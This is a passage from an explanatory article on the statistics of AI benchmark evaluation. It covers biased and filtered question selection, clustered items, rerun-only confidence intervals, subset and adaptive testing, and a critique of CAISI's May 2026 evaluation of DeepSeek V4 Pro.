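The logistic shape is an assumption. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimated horizon was 59 minutes in March 2025. The model completed about 60% of the tasks that took humans one to two hours, but none of those that took two to four hours. A logistic curve cannot drop that abruptly, so failures on the longest tasks pulled the whole curve down, and the estimated horizon fell below task lengths at which the model succeeded more than half the time.

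## Test items not drawn at random: a biased sample, filtered questions and clusters

The tests in the earlier sections treat the 400 questions as independent random draws from all questions of their kind. An evaluator who draws questions this way doesn't need to know what makes them hard, because the sample's mix of subjects, wordings and difficulties will differ from the population's only by chance. A simple formula gives the typical size of the resulting error. With right-or-wrong grading, the standard error of a model's score on 400 random questions is at most 2.5 points, however many questions the population contains.

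In a probability sample, every item in the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Benchmarks are seldom built this way. Their makers collect questions from exams, websites and volunteers, drop the ones that look flawed or easy, and stop when they have enough. Nobody has a list of all graduate-level chemistry questions, for example, so they can't be sampled at random.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, work around the missing list by treating the benchmark as the whole population. An evaluator can then draw questions from it at random and make a valid statement about the full benchmark, but not about questions outside it.

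### A sample biased towards rejected answers

To show the effect of biased sampling, Kawano and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which people chatted with language models, rated every response from 1 to 100 and chose which response to continue from. They treated its 68,371 rated responses, divided into 63 groups, as the complete population, so they knew each group's true average rating. They drew samples in which a response the user had rejected was about twice as likely to appear as one the user had chosen, and analysed each sample as if it were random. They repeated this 100 times.

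Users gave the responses they chose an average score of 81.7 and the others 54.1, so a sample with too many rejected responses has an average that is too low. The sampling rates imply that users had chosen about four in ten responses, which makes the error a little under four points. Collecting more ratings did not reduce this error. The confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

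When Kawano and colleagues sampled the same data at random, the typical error for a group was about 2.5 points with 10% of the responses and 1.7 points with 20%, and the 95% intervals contained the true average 95% of the time. By a rough calculation, a bias of just under four points would lower that coverage to about 70% with the smaller sample and 40% with the larger one.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. By his formula, the error of a sample average, in standard deviations of the outcome, is

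*r* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*),

where *f* is the share of the population in the sample and *r* is the correlation between an item's selection and its outcome. In the PRISM experiment, with 5% of the responses, the correlation was only 0.029. The error is then 0.029 × 4.36, or about 0.13 standard deviations. A random sample of 63 ratings would have a typical error of that size, and the biased sample had about 3,400.

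Comparing two models on the same items removes part of the bias, because a sample with too many hard questions lowers both scores. Some bias remains if selection depends on which model does better. For example, a company might test a new support chatbot on logged conversations, many of them chosen because customers complained about the reference model's answer. The sample then has too many items that the reference failed.

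Even a slight bias of this kind can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose the two models are equally accurate and disagree on a quarter of all items, but an item that only the new model solves is 1.2 times as likely to enter the test as an item that only the reference solves. The new model's expected share of the discordant items is then 1.2/2.2, or 54.5%. McNemar's test at a nominal 5% gives a false alarm 16% of the time with 400 questions and 83% of the time with 4,000. As with the wrong statistical models in the previous section, more data raises the false-alarm rate.

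Adding an AI judge does not solve this. In prediction-powered inference, the judge grades every response, and the evaluator corrects the judge's average by its average error on the responses that people graded. If people graded a biased sample, the correction is biased too. In PRISM, users rated the responses they chose about 28 points above the others, but the judge's scores for the two groups differed by only about 5 points. The judge would therefore remove less than a fifth of the bias. The evaluator can't detect the remaining bias from the graded responses, because they contain no information about the responses that nobody graded.

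### Questions that an earlier model failed

Benchmark makers often deliberately bias their selection of questions to keep a test hard. They give each draft question to an existing model and include it only if the model fails.

Suppose a benchmark maker has 1,000 draft questions, some easier and some harder. The reference model and the new model each solve an easier question with probability 0.9 and a harder one with probability 0.3. The reference model answers every question once, and the benchmark maker keeps only the ones it fails.

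| Kind of question | Drafts | Chance that either model solves one | Reference fails | New model solves, of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 500 | 0.9 | 50 | 45 |
| Harder | 500 | 0.3 | 350 | 105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.6 on average | 400 | 150 |

The new model scores 150 out of 400, or 37.5%, while the reference's recorded score on the same questions is 0%. All 150 discordant items favor the new model, so the paired test shows an improvement every time, although the models are identical. When the reference answers the 400 questions again, it also scores 37.5%, because the filter kept 50 easier questions that it would usually get right and many harder ones that it solves three times in ten.

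The size of this rebound depends on how random the model's answers are. If the average chance of solving a draft question is *μ* and the variance of that chance between questions is *V*, the expected score on a rerun is

*μ* − *V* / (1 − *μ*).

In the example, *μ* is 0.6 and *V* is 0.09, which gives a rerun score of 0.375. If every question were equally hard, *V* would be zero, the filter would keep questions purely by luck, and the reference would score 0.6 again. If the reference always gave the same answer to the same question, *V* would be 0.24 and the rerun score would be zero.

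Rerunning the reference removes the effect of luck, but the filter also selects questions the reference is particularly weak on. Suppose both models average 60% but have different strengths. The reference solves half of the drafts with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.5, and the new model has these probabilities reversed. The reference again fails about 400 drafts, 150 from its stronger half and 250 from its weaker half. When both models are run on those 400 drafts, the reference scores 57.5% and the new model scores 62.5%.

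That five-point lead comes entirely from the filter. A paired test at the nominal 5% level is significant about 28% of the time with 400 retained questions and about 95% of the time with 2,500.

### What filtering did to Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of the same name, with 2,500 questions written by subject experts. Before an expert could submit a question, the organisers' system tried it on several of the strongest models of the time and rejected it if the models answered correctly. The surviving questions went through two rounds of human review, and after release the organisers invited the public to report errors.

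By design, the models used for filtering therefore failed nearly every question at least once, so their answers at submission cannot serve as a baseline for a later model. When they answered the finished benchmark again, they scored low but above zero, as the formula predicts for models whose answers vary between attempts.

Using several filter models reduces the effect of luck. In the 1,000-question example, if a question were kept only when five independent copies of the reference all failed it, about 84 questions would remain, almost all from the harder half. Each copy would score 30% on a rerun, which is its true rate on harder questions. But the filter still selects questions that each filter model is weak on, so a comparison between a filter model and a later one favours the later one, even if both answer the finished benchmark from scratch. A comparison between two later models is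 fairer, unless one of them is closely related to a filter model and shares its weaknesses.

The filter would also have produced low scores for the models at launch whatever the size of the gap between AI models and human experts. Phan and colleagues present those scores as evidence of a large gap, and there may well have been one, but the scores don't establish it.

This kind of filter also raises the share of questions with a wrong official answer. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question passes the filter. Suppose 2% of draft questions have a wrong official answer and the filter models solve 90% of the others. Then 17% of the surviving questions will have a wrong official answer, unless reviewers catch the errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the benchmark's physics questions and found 16 whose official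 answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

The 99 questions were not a random sample either. The researchers had included only text questions that had a single exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may be different for the rest of the benchmark.

Wrong official answers cause few false alarms in a paired test, because both models usually fail the question and it drops out of the comparison, but they do hide real differences. If 16% of questions have wrong official answers, a true gap of five points shrinks to 4.2, and the evaluator needs about a fifth more questions to detect it. A model that has memorised the published answers has an unfair advantage on these questions, since it gets credit for repeating the mistake.

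### Questions that come in groups

An evaluator who counts related questions as independent can reach a wrong conclusion even when the set of questions is unbiased. Suppose the 400 questions in the running example come from 40 passages, ten on each. If the new model interprets a passage more accurately than the reference does, it will probably do better on several of that passage's questions.

Let *ρ* be the correlation between the new model's lead on one question and its lead on another question from the same group. With *m* questions per group, grouping multiplies the variance of the measured gap by

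1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2 between questions on the same passage, the variance is 2.8 times what the evaluator calculates by treating the questions as independent. The true standard error is therefore √2.8, or 1.67, times the calculated one. A threshold of 1.96 calculated standard errors is only 1.96/1.67, or 1.17, true standard errors, so the difference between two equally capable models will exceed it about 24% of the time, instead of 5%.

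| Correlation within a group | Independent questions that 400 are worth | False-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test | Corrected p-value for the 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 5% | 0.046 |
| 0.05 | 276 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 211 | 16% | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 143 | 24% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 40% | 0.39 |

A correlation of 0.05 is enough to make the new model's lead statistically insignificant. At 0.2, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −3 to 13 points, and the chance of detecting a true five-point gain falls from 52% to 22%.

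Adding questions on the same passages improves precision only up to a limit. With 40 passages and a within-passage correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of questions would give no more precision than 200 independent ones. To detect a five-point gain 80% of the time, an evaluator needs about 220 passages with ten questions each (2,200 questions), or about 780 passages with one question each.

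Miller recommends a cluster-robust standard error, which estimates the noise from whole groups. For each group *g*, the evaluator takes the new model's wins minus the reference's wins, *D*, and subtracts the number expected from the overall gap, which is the group's size *m* times the average gap per question *d*. With *n* questions in total, the standard error is

√(Σ (*D* − *m* × *d*)²) / *n*,

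where the sum runs over the groups. When questions in a group tend to go the same way, the group totals are more spread out and the standard error is larger. The evaluator does not have to estimate the correlation or say what form it takes.

In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) extend the method to other measures of accuracy and to tests of whether a new model is no worse than a reference. They simulated 2,000 test sets in each of many conditions, with 50 to 200 groups of 100 to 300 observations. When observations within a group were strongly and equally correlated, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 18% to 45% of the time. Increasing the number of groups from 50 to 200 made almost no difference. Cluster-robust intervals contained the true value 91% to 95% of the time.

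The correlation in those simulations, 0.8, is far higher than most evaluators will see, and the groups are large. The results on the number of groups are more widely useful. The cluster-robust intervals had their lowest coverage with 50 groups, and Hong and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold when there are few groups. With five groups, an evaluator who uses 1.96 standard errors will wrongly report a difference between equally good models at least 12% of the time.

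The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a group. Hong and colleagues advise using the highest level at which groups are independent. If several passages come from the same book, the group is the book. Whether subjects count as groups depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. If the evaluator cares only about the 14 subjects in a benchmark, they are a fixed list and do not count as groups. If the 14 subjects stand for academic knowledge in general, they are a sample, and the evaluator has only 14 groups.

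### Rerunning the same tasks

The questions can also be treated as either a fixed list or a sample. NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, described earlier, comes from its report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026). In that report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues work out how the choice changes the confidence interval. They ran 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages).

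The usual interval, based on the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √*n*, is valid for generalised accuracy. It is much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation from sampling questions, while benchmark accuracy concerns only the questions in the benchmark. Collecting repeated answers to each question narrows the interval for generalised accuracy, as Miller's formula predicts.

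Keller and colleagues propose a third method, a generalised linear mixed model. Like 1PL from the previous section, it has an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and it treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. All 22 models provide information about each question's difficulty, which helps to estimate each model's score. The estimated scores were close to those from the simpler methods, and the intervals were the narrowest of the three. The method requires extra assumptions, and NIST limits its claim to cases where the statistical model is well specified.

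The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about a small table of penguins and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. The penguin questions differed more from one another, and the answers to each were more consistent. If a benchmark maker filtered both tasks by one model's failures, that model's score would rebound more on the logic task, because more of its failures there are due to chance.

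The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the models than the physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A benchmark maker who uses those labels to balance a set could therefore end up with one that is unbalanced for the models.

Many published intervals are valid only for benchmark accuracy, although readers usually interpret them as intervals for generalised accuracy. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) lists several benchmarks, including MLE-bench and PaperBench, whose intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same items. OpenAI uses a similar method in its system cards and acknowledges that it "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

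For the running example, the table shows how often an evaluator who counts only the noise in the answers would declare a difference between two models that are equally capable over all questions of this kind. As in the earlier calculation, we assume that the noise from the choice of questions is half the noise from a single set of answers.

| Answers per question | Standard error from reruns only (points) | Full standard error (points) | False-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test |
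|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 11% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 19% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 42% |

Extra reruns make the measurement more precise but the test less trustworthy, because the test's interval narrows towards zero width while the noise from the questions stays the same.

Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The intervals on its leaderboard include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they clearly separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Messing used 22,198 runs of 17 models under six harnesses (the software through which a model issues its commands) to add the noise from the choice of tasks and harness, after which none of the 16 pairs was clearly separated.

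Some models do better with one harness and some with another. Messing estimates that this interaction has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models run under a single harness, the interaction alone adds an error of up to about ten points to the gap between them (at 95% confidence). A company that will use the same harness as the leaderboard can leave this error out, but an evaluator who claims that one model is better at command-line work in general has to include it.

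Messing finds the same pattern with AI judges as in the PRISM experiment. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena matches, one judge with one prompt scored the matches, and the target was the average over three judges and five prompts. The 95% intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000, because they narrowed around a slightly wrong value.

### Choosing fewer questions on purpose

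Evaluators also choose questions non-randomly to save money. A full run of one model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, can cost more than $9,000. Several methods are meant to give nearly the same result from a small, carefully chosen subset.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough*, tested such methods on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, a random tenth of the questions estimated a model's full score with an average error of 3.2 points. The best of the existing selection methods had an error of 3.0 points, and the others had errors of 3.3 to 22 points. On ten benchmarks of multi-step agent tasks, a random tenth had an error of 5.5 points.

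Random subsets occasionally miss by much more than that, because AI models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. A subset that is too easy is too easy for nearly every model, so testing more models does not average out the error. Ling and colleagues reduce this risk with BestRand, which draws many random subsets from a larger pool, runs a few cheap models on the pool, and keeps the subset on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. BestRand lowered the average error on text benchmarks from 3.2 to 2.7 points.

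Comparing two models cancels the error they share, but each model's own error remains. At the running example's correlation of 0.47, the error in the gap between their scores is about as large as the error in a single score. A random tenth of a benchmark is therefore too small to show a five-point gain reliably, although it may be enough to estimate a model's rough position on a leaderboard.

Selection methods that rely on earlier models' results are especially risky when the new model is better than those models, as is usually the case when an evaluator wants to know whether it has overtaken them. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which none of these methods consistently beat a random subset in that situation.

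Adaptive testing goes further and picks the questions during the test, as some school examinations do. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, first estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 earlier models, using the two-parameter statistical model from the previous section. During the test, they re-estimate the new model's ability after each answer and then ask the question with the most Fisher information, which is

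discrimination² × *P* × (1 − *P*),

where *P* is the model's estimated chance of solving the question. A question with a discrimination of 1 that the model solves half the time provides 0.25 units. One that is three units of ability too easy provides only 0.045, so a strong model skips the easy questions.

Hofmann and colleagues tried this on saved stages of six models during training. They used each score to predict the model's rank on a different benchmark of the same ability. With ten questions per benchmark, predictions from the adaptive test were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for a fixed set. With 143 questions, the two were about equally accurate (8.6 and 8.7), although the adaptive scores fluctuated much less from one stage of training to the next. They also found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong official answers. Adaptive testing tends to skip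 low-discrimination questions, which partly protects it from errors like those in Humanity's Last Exam.

In adaptive testing, a new model and a reference model that differ in ability answer different questions, so the evaluator can't use the paired test. The measured gap then depends on difficulty estimates from the earlier models, which the method treats as exact. If some kinds of question are much easier for the new model than for the earlier ones, those estimates are wrong for it, and the confidence interval does not reflect the error.

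### What each remedy leaves uncorrected

The table lists the main remedies and the errors that remain after each.

| Remedy | Error it corrects | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from a list of items | Biased selection within the list | Any difference between the list and the wider population |
| Weighting by the chance of selection | Biased selection, if the chances are known | Mistakes in the chances, and items that had no chance of selection |
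| Rerunning the reference | Unlucky failures that got questions through a filter | The filter's bias against the reference's own weaknesses |
| Fresh items | An old filter, and answers the model memorised | Whatever bias the new items' authors introduce |
| Cluster-robust standard errors | Underestimated noise from related questions | Biased selection, and unreliable intervals when groups are few |
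| Adaptive testing | Wasted questions that are too easy or too hard | Errors in difficulty estimates from earlier models |

Cluster methods and larger standard errors address noise, and the other methods mostly address bias. An evaluator often needs both kinds, since a correctly calculated interval around a biased estimate can still miss the true value. Evaluators also choose whole benchmarks by hand, which the next section discusses using the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

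In principle, weighting can correct even for a filter. The evaluator gives each kept question a weight of one divided by the chance that the reference fails it. In the 1,000-question example, easier questions are kept with probability 0.1 and get a weight of 10, and harder ones are kept with probability 0.7 and get a weight of about 1.4. The new model's correct answers on 45 easier and 105 harder questions then add up to 450 + 150 = 600 out of 1,000, which is its true score of 60%. The same method removes the false five-point lead in the example of the two models with different strengths.

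Weighting makes the estimate less precise. In the first example, 50 questions carry half the total weight, so the 400 kept questions give only about as much precision as 175 equally weighted ones. The evaluator also has to run the reference many times on each question to estimate how often it fails. Questions that the reference always solves never pass the filter, so weighting cannot correct for their absence. With a filter of several strong models, as in Humanity's Last Exam, there would be many such questions, and the evaluator can make valid claims only about questions that the filter models sometimes fail.

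Rerunning the reference is much cheaper, and an evaluator should always do it when a benchmark's makers used that model as a filter. In the 1,000-question example, it lowers the false-alarm rate from 100% to the nominal 5%, because the two models are identical on every question. But in the example with different strengths, the rate remains 28%. A reference that was not used in the filter avoids both problems, though a developer comparing a model with its direct predecessor may not be able to choose one.

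Fresh items remove the old filter, but the people who contribute them can introduce a new one. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, outside researchers can contribute original datasets and tasks to NIST's programme of secret tests, and NIST then runs leading models on them and gives the contributors the results. The secrecy prevents models from memorising the answers, but contributors still decide which questions to send. If they test their drafts on current models and send only the questions those models fail, the secret dataset will favour later models just as a public one would.

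## The US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

An evaluator can bias a comparison by choosing benchmarks as easily as by choosing questions, and a developer promoting a model has a reason to do so. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, a model that anyone can download and run, and published scores that put it close to the best American models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, published its own evaluation on 1 May. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the US frontier.

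### Nine benchmarks and one rating

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. In the hacking benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, the model must break into deliberately vulnerable programs. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps secret, the model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, is also not public, although a few outside parties may have seen its tasks. The table gives the percentage scores of V4 Pro and three American reference models, with 95% intervals for the overall ratings.

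| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (imputed) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | missing | 63 | 79 |
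| Maths | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| | **Overall rating** | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

The ratings come from a one-parameter item response (1PL) fit to 35 models on 16 benchmarks, seven more than the table lists. The fit weights domains equally, and benchmarks equally within each domain. A 400-point rating lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, and a 200-point lead by about three.

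CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommends, and gave all models the same agent software and token budgets. To check for mistakes in the set-up, it tested V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond and measured a score of 90.4%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. DeepSeek had reported 90.1%, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. This match rules out a loss of more than about four points from set-up faults on multiple-choice science questions. It gives less assurance about long software tasks, where a fault could cause errors at many more steps.

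### Better than GPT-5.4 mini, or similar?

Each 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the standard error is 14.3 points for V4 Pro and 23.5 for GPT-5.4 mini. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between the two models is √(14.3² + 23.5²), or 27.5 points.

| Reference model | V4 Pro's gap | Ratio of odds | *z* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
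| GPT-5.4 mini | 51 ahead | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| Opus 4.6 | 199 behind | 3.1 | 10 | effectively 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 460 behind | 14 | 23 | effectively 0 |

Random variation in the measured answers cannot explain V4 Pro's deficit to Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5. V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini falls just short of significance at the 5% level if the errors in the two models' ratings are assumed to be independent. But the two models attempted mostly the same tasks, so an error in a task's estimated difficulty affects both ratings. A correlation of only 0.12 between the rating errors would make the lead significant. A paired test on the task-by-task results could settle this, but CAISI published only the totals.

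CAISI calls the two ratings "similar", which is a claim of no important difference and so needs a margin. CAISI stated none, before or after the run. The 90% interval for the gap runs from 6 to 96 points, so the claim passes the confidence-bound rule with a margin of 100 points, which corresponds to odds 1.8 times as high, but fails with a margin of 50. The headline depends on V4 Pro performing "similarly to GPT-5", a model released about eight months earlier, and that claim also lacks a margin. The table of ratings leaves out GPT-5, so readers cannot repeat the calculation for the most important comparison.

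The similarity to GPT-5.4 mini also supports CAISI's finding on price. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts. If each model were equally likely to be cheaper on each benchmark, a split of 5–2 or more uneven would occur about 45% of the time, so the count is weak evidence about costs on other kinds of work.

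### What the intervals leave out

In a one-parameter fit, AI models that attempt the same tasks rank by their weighted total score, so the choice of weights matters a good deal. When the score gaps are averaged within each domain and then across domains, V4 Pro is 7.7 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 and 20 behind GPT-5.5. It is 2.0 percentage points ahead of GPT-5.4 mini on the four domains where both have scores. In all three comparisons, one percentage point corresponds to 23 to 26 rating points.

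Other defensible weights would have given a different gap to Opus 4.6:

| Weighting | V4 Pro behind Opus 4.6 (percentage points) | Rough equivalent in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal domains, as CAISI chose | 7.7 | 199 |
| Nine equal benchmarks | 4.8 | 120 |
| Without abstract reasoning | 5.3 | 140 |
| Without maths | 10.3 | 270 |

The published intervals imply a gap of 199 ± 39 points, and most of these alternatives lie outside that range. ARC-AGI-2 is the only one of the nine benchmarks in its domain, so it counts as much as the three maths benchmarks together. Sampling theory can't determine the right weights, because they depend on what the reader wants the model for. An interval that treats the weights as fixed doesn't account for that choice. V4 Pro remains behind Opus 4.6 under all four weightings, so their ranking is much more reliable than the size of the gap.

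The maths scores are also a weak point. All four models scored 90% or more, which leaves little room for a better model to show its advantage, and the models differ by only a few problems. OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30 problems, so V4 Pro's lead there of seven percentage points over GPT-5.4 mini is about two problems. Yet if the two models had tied on maths, V4 Pro's overall lead would have been roughly 22 points instead of 51.

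Small details of the set-up can change scores by that much. In July, CAISI evaluated another downloadable Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI used a maths prompt that Z.ai recommends, which tells the model how to lay out its answer. Without the prompt, scores on the maths benchmarks were 5–10% lower.

In the May table, one cell is partly estimated and another is missing. V4 Pro attempted only some of the hacking challenges, and CAISI estimated the rest of its score from the item response fit. That estimate assumes that a model's results elsewhere predict its hacking ability, an assumption that a separate cyber benchmark should test. CAISI did not explain how it chose the challenges that V4 Pro attempted. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because of technical problems with the run, so its rating comes from four domains and V4 Pro's from five. The missing domain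 probably contributes to GPT-5.4 mini's wider interval, but a wider interval doesn't correct for the chance that the model might be unusually strong or weak in that domain.

The July assessment also gives a standard error for each benchmark score, including V4 Pro's, and these suggest that CAISI counted repeated answers to the same question as separate questions. On PUMaC 2024, which has 55 problems, V4 Pro scored 96.4% with a standard error of 1.3 points. That score is 212 correct answers out of 220, or four attempts at each problem, and 1.3 points is the standard error for 220 independent answers. If a model tends to get the same problem right or wrong every time, the true standard error for problems of this kind is closer to 2.5 points.

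The error may be larger on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark that CAISI added in July. It awards up to 16 flags on each of 41 software flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% with a standard error of 0.9 points, which is about what three runs would give if all 41 × 16 flags in each run were independent, making about 2,000 results. But a model that can't get started on a flaw misses most of its flags. If the model always won either all or none of a flaw's flags across the three runs, the standard error would be more than six points. The correct figure is somewhere between the two. CAISI had less excuse than most evaluators for this error, since it helped write NIST's February report on benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Neither assessment explains how CAISI calculated the intervals around the overall ratings, so it is unclear whether they have the same fault.

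### Two choices of benchmarks

CAISI reports that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but on CAISI's suite it looked about eight months behind. CAISI says that it "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite", so it did not choose benchmarks after seeing how the models scored.

The results on the nine benchmarks show why this precaution matters. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by an average of 1.8 points on five of them (the three maths sets and the two science sets) and trailed it by an average of 13 points on the other four. An evaluator who could choose among the nine after the run could have reported that V4 Pro had caught up, or that it was far behind, without misstating any score.

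CAISI did not follow its own rule in every chart. One figure compares DeepSeek's benchmarks with a second group, captioned as benchmarks from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". Because CAISI chose that group by its results, the contrast looks sharper than it would with the whole suite. The overall rating avoids this problem because it uses all nine benchmarks.

DeepSeek's own claim was also more modest than CAISI's summary of its data. In its technical report, as quoted by Willison, DeepSeek says the model falls marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The scores it published include some poor ones, such as 57.9% on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, against 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The disagreement is therefore better described as one over the size of the lag, which DeepSeek puts at three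 to six months and CAISI at eight.

Part of that difference comes from how the two ran the same benchmark. DeepSeek reported 80.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, while CAISI measured 74%. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. This is a reason to compare V4 Pro only with reference models that CAISI also ran. CAISI measured 79% for Opus 4.6, which puts it ahead of V4 Pro, but using DeepSeek's 80.6% instead would put V4 Pro ahead.

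A comparison with CAISI's earlier work shows how much the headline result depends on the newer benchmarks. In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using eight benchmarks and GPT-5 as a reference. CAISI used four of those benchmarks again in the May suite.

| Benchmark | GPT-5, December report | V4 Pro, May report |
|---|---|---|
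| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0 | 74 |
| GPQA | 86.9 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 91.9 | 97 |

V4 Pro is ahead of GPT-5 on all four benchmarks. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations, which could account for some of the lead. Otherwise, the finding that V4 Pro is only level with GPT-5 must come from other benchmarks, where V4 Pro did worse. One explanation is that developers train towards well-known public benchmarks, so scores on those overstate ability. Another is that V4 Pro really is strong in maths and science and weak elsewhere. A secret maths test could help distinguish the two explanations, but CAISI's suite does not have one.

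Fixing the suite in advance protects against choosing benchmarks by their results, but the people who fixed it had already seen years of results from similar models. CAISI did not point to a dated public list of the benchmarks that outsiders could check. CAISI also has an interest in the result. It is part of the US government, and the White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. Its first such evaluation covered three older DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that this evaluation showed "American AI dominates". None of this makes the scores wrong, and CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American equivalent, a finding that did not favor the American model. But an evaluator with an interest in the result benefits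 more than most from publishing its plan first.

### Eight months as a unit

A lag in months is easy to understand, even for readers who don't know what a rating point means. The evaluator finds the American model with the same rating and counts the months between the two release dates. CAISI also fits trend lines to each country's leading models and reports that the American line tends to be roughly eight months ahead, but it gives no uncertainty interval for that estimate.

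The uncertainty in the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5 can be roughly converted to months. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, six months after GPT-5, and its rating is about 200 points higher, so the frontier rose by about 33 points a month. If GPT-5's rating is as precise as V4 Pro's, the gap between them is uncertain by about 40 points, or a little over a month in either direction. The choice of benchmarks could easily change the estimate by more than that.

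The conversion from points to months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. GPT-5.5 rated 261 points above Opus 4.6 less than three months after it, a pace of nearly 90 points a month. At that pace, eight months is about 700 points, whereas at about 33 points a month it is about 260. Two countries can therefore stay the same number of months apart while the gap in what their models can do grows quickly. Release dates also distort the comparison, since a company that holds a finished model back for testing looks slower than it is.

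Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, take CAISI's chart to show that downloadable models are falling further behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reads it the same way. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, however, the UK AI Security Institute found that the gap had narrowed. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute compares downloadable models with closed ones and CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, but the comparisons overlap heavily because the leading downloadable models are Chinese. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites estimates that put the gap at about seven months and suggests that it may be widening.

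The published estimates of the gap for the same model range from three to eight months, and they disagree about whether it is growing. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), published shortly before CAISI's report, argues that treating the gap as a single "distance" hides which capabilities it consists of. CAISI's table supports this, because V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 in science, slightly ahead in maths and far behind in hacking and abstract reasoning. A company choosing a maths tutor and an official worried about cyberattacks should draw different conclusions from these results. CAISI did not respond to these objections in its later assessments.

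### A different suite in July

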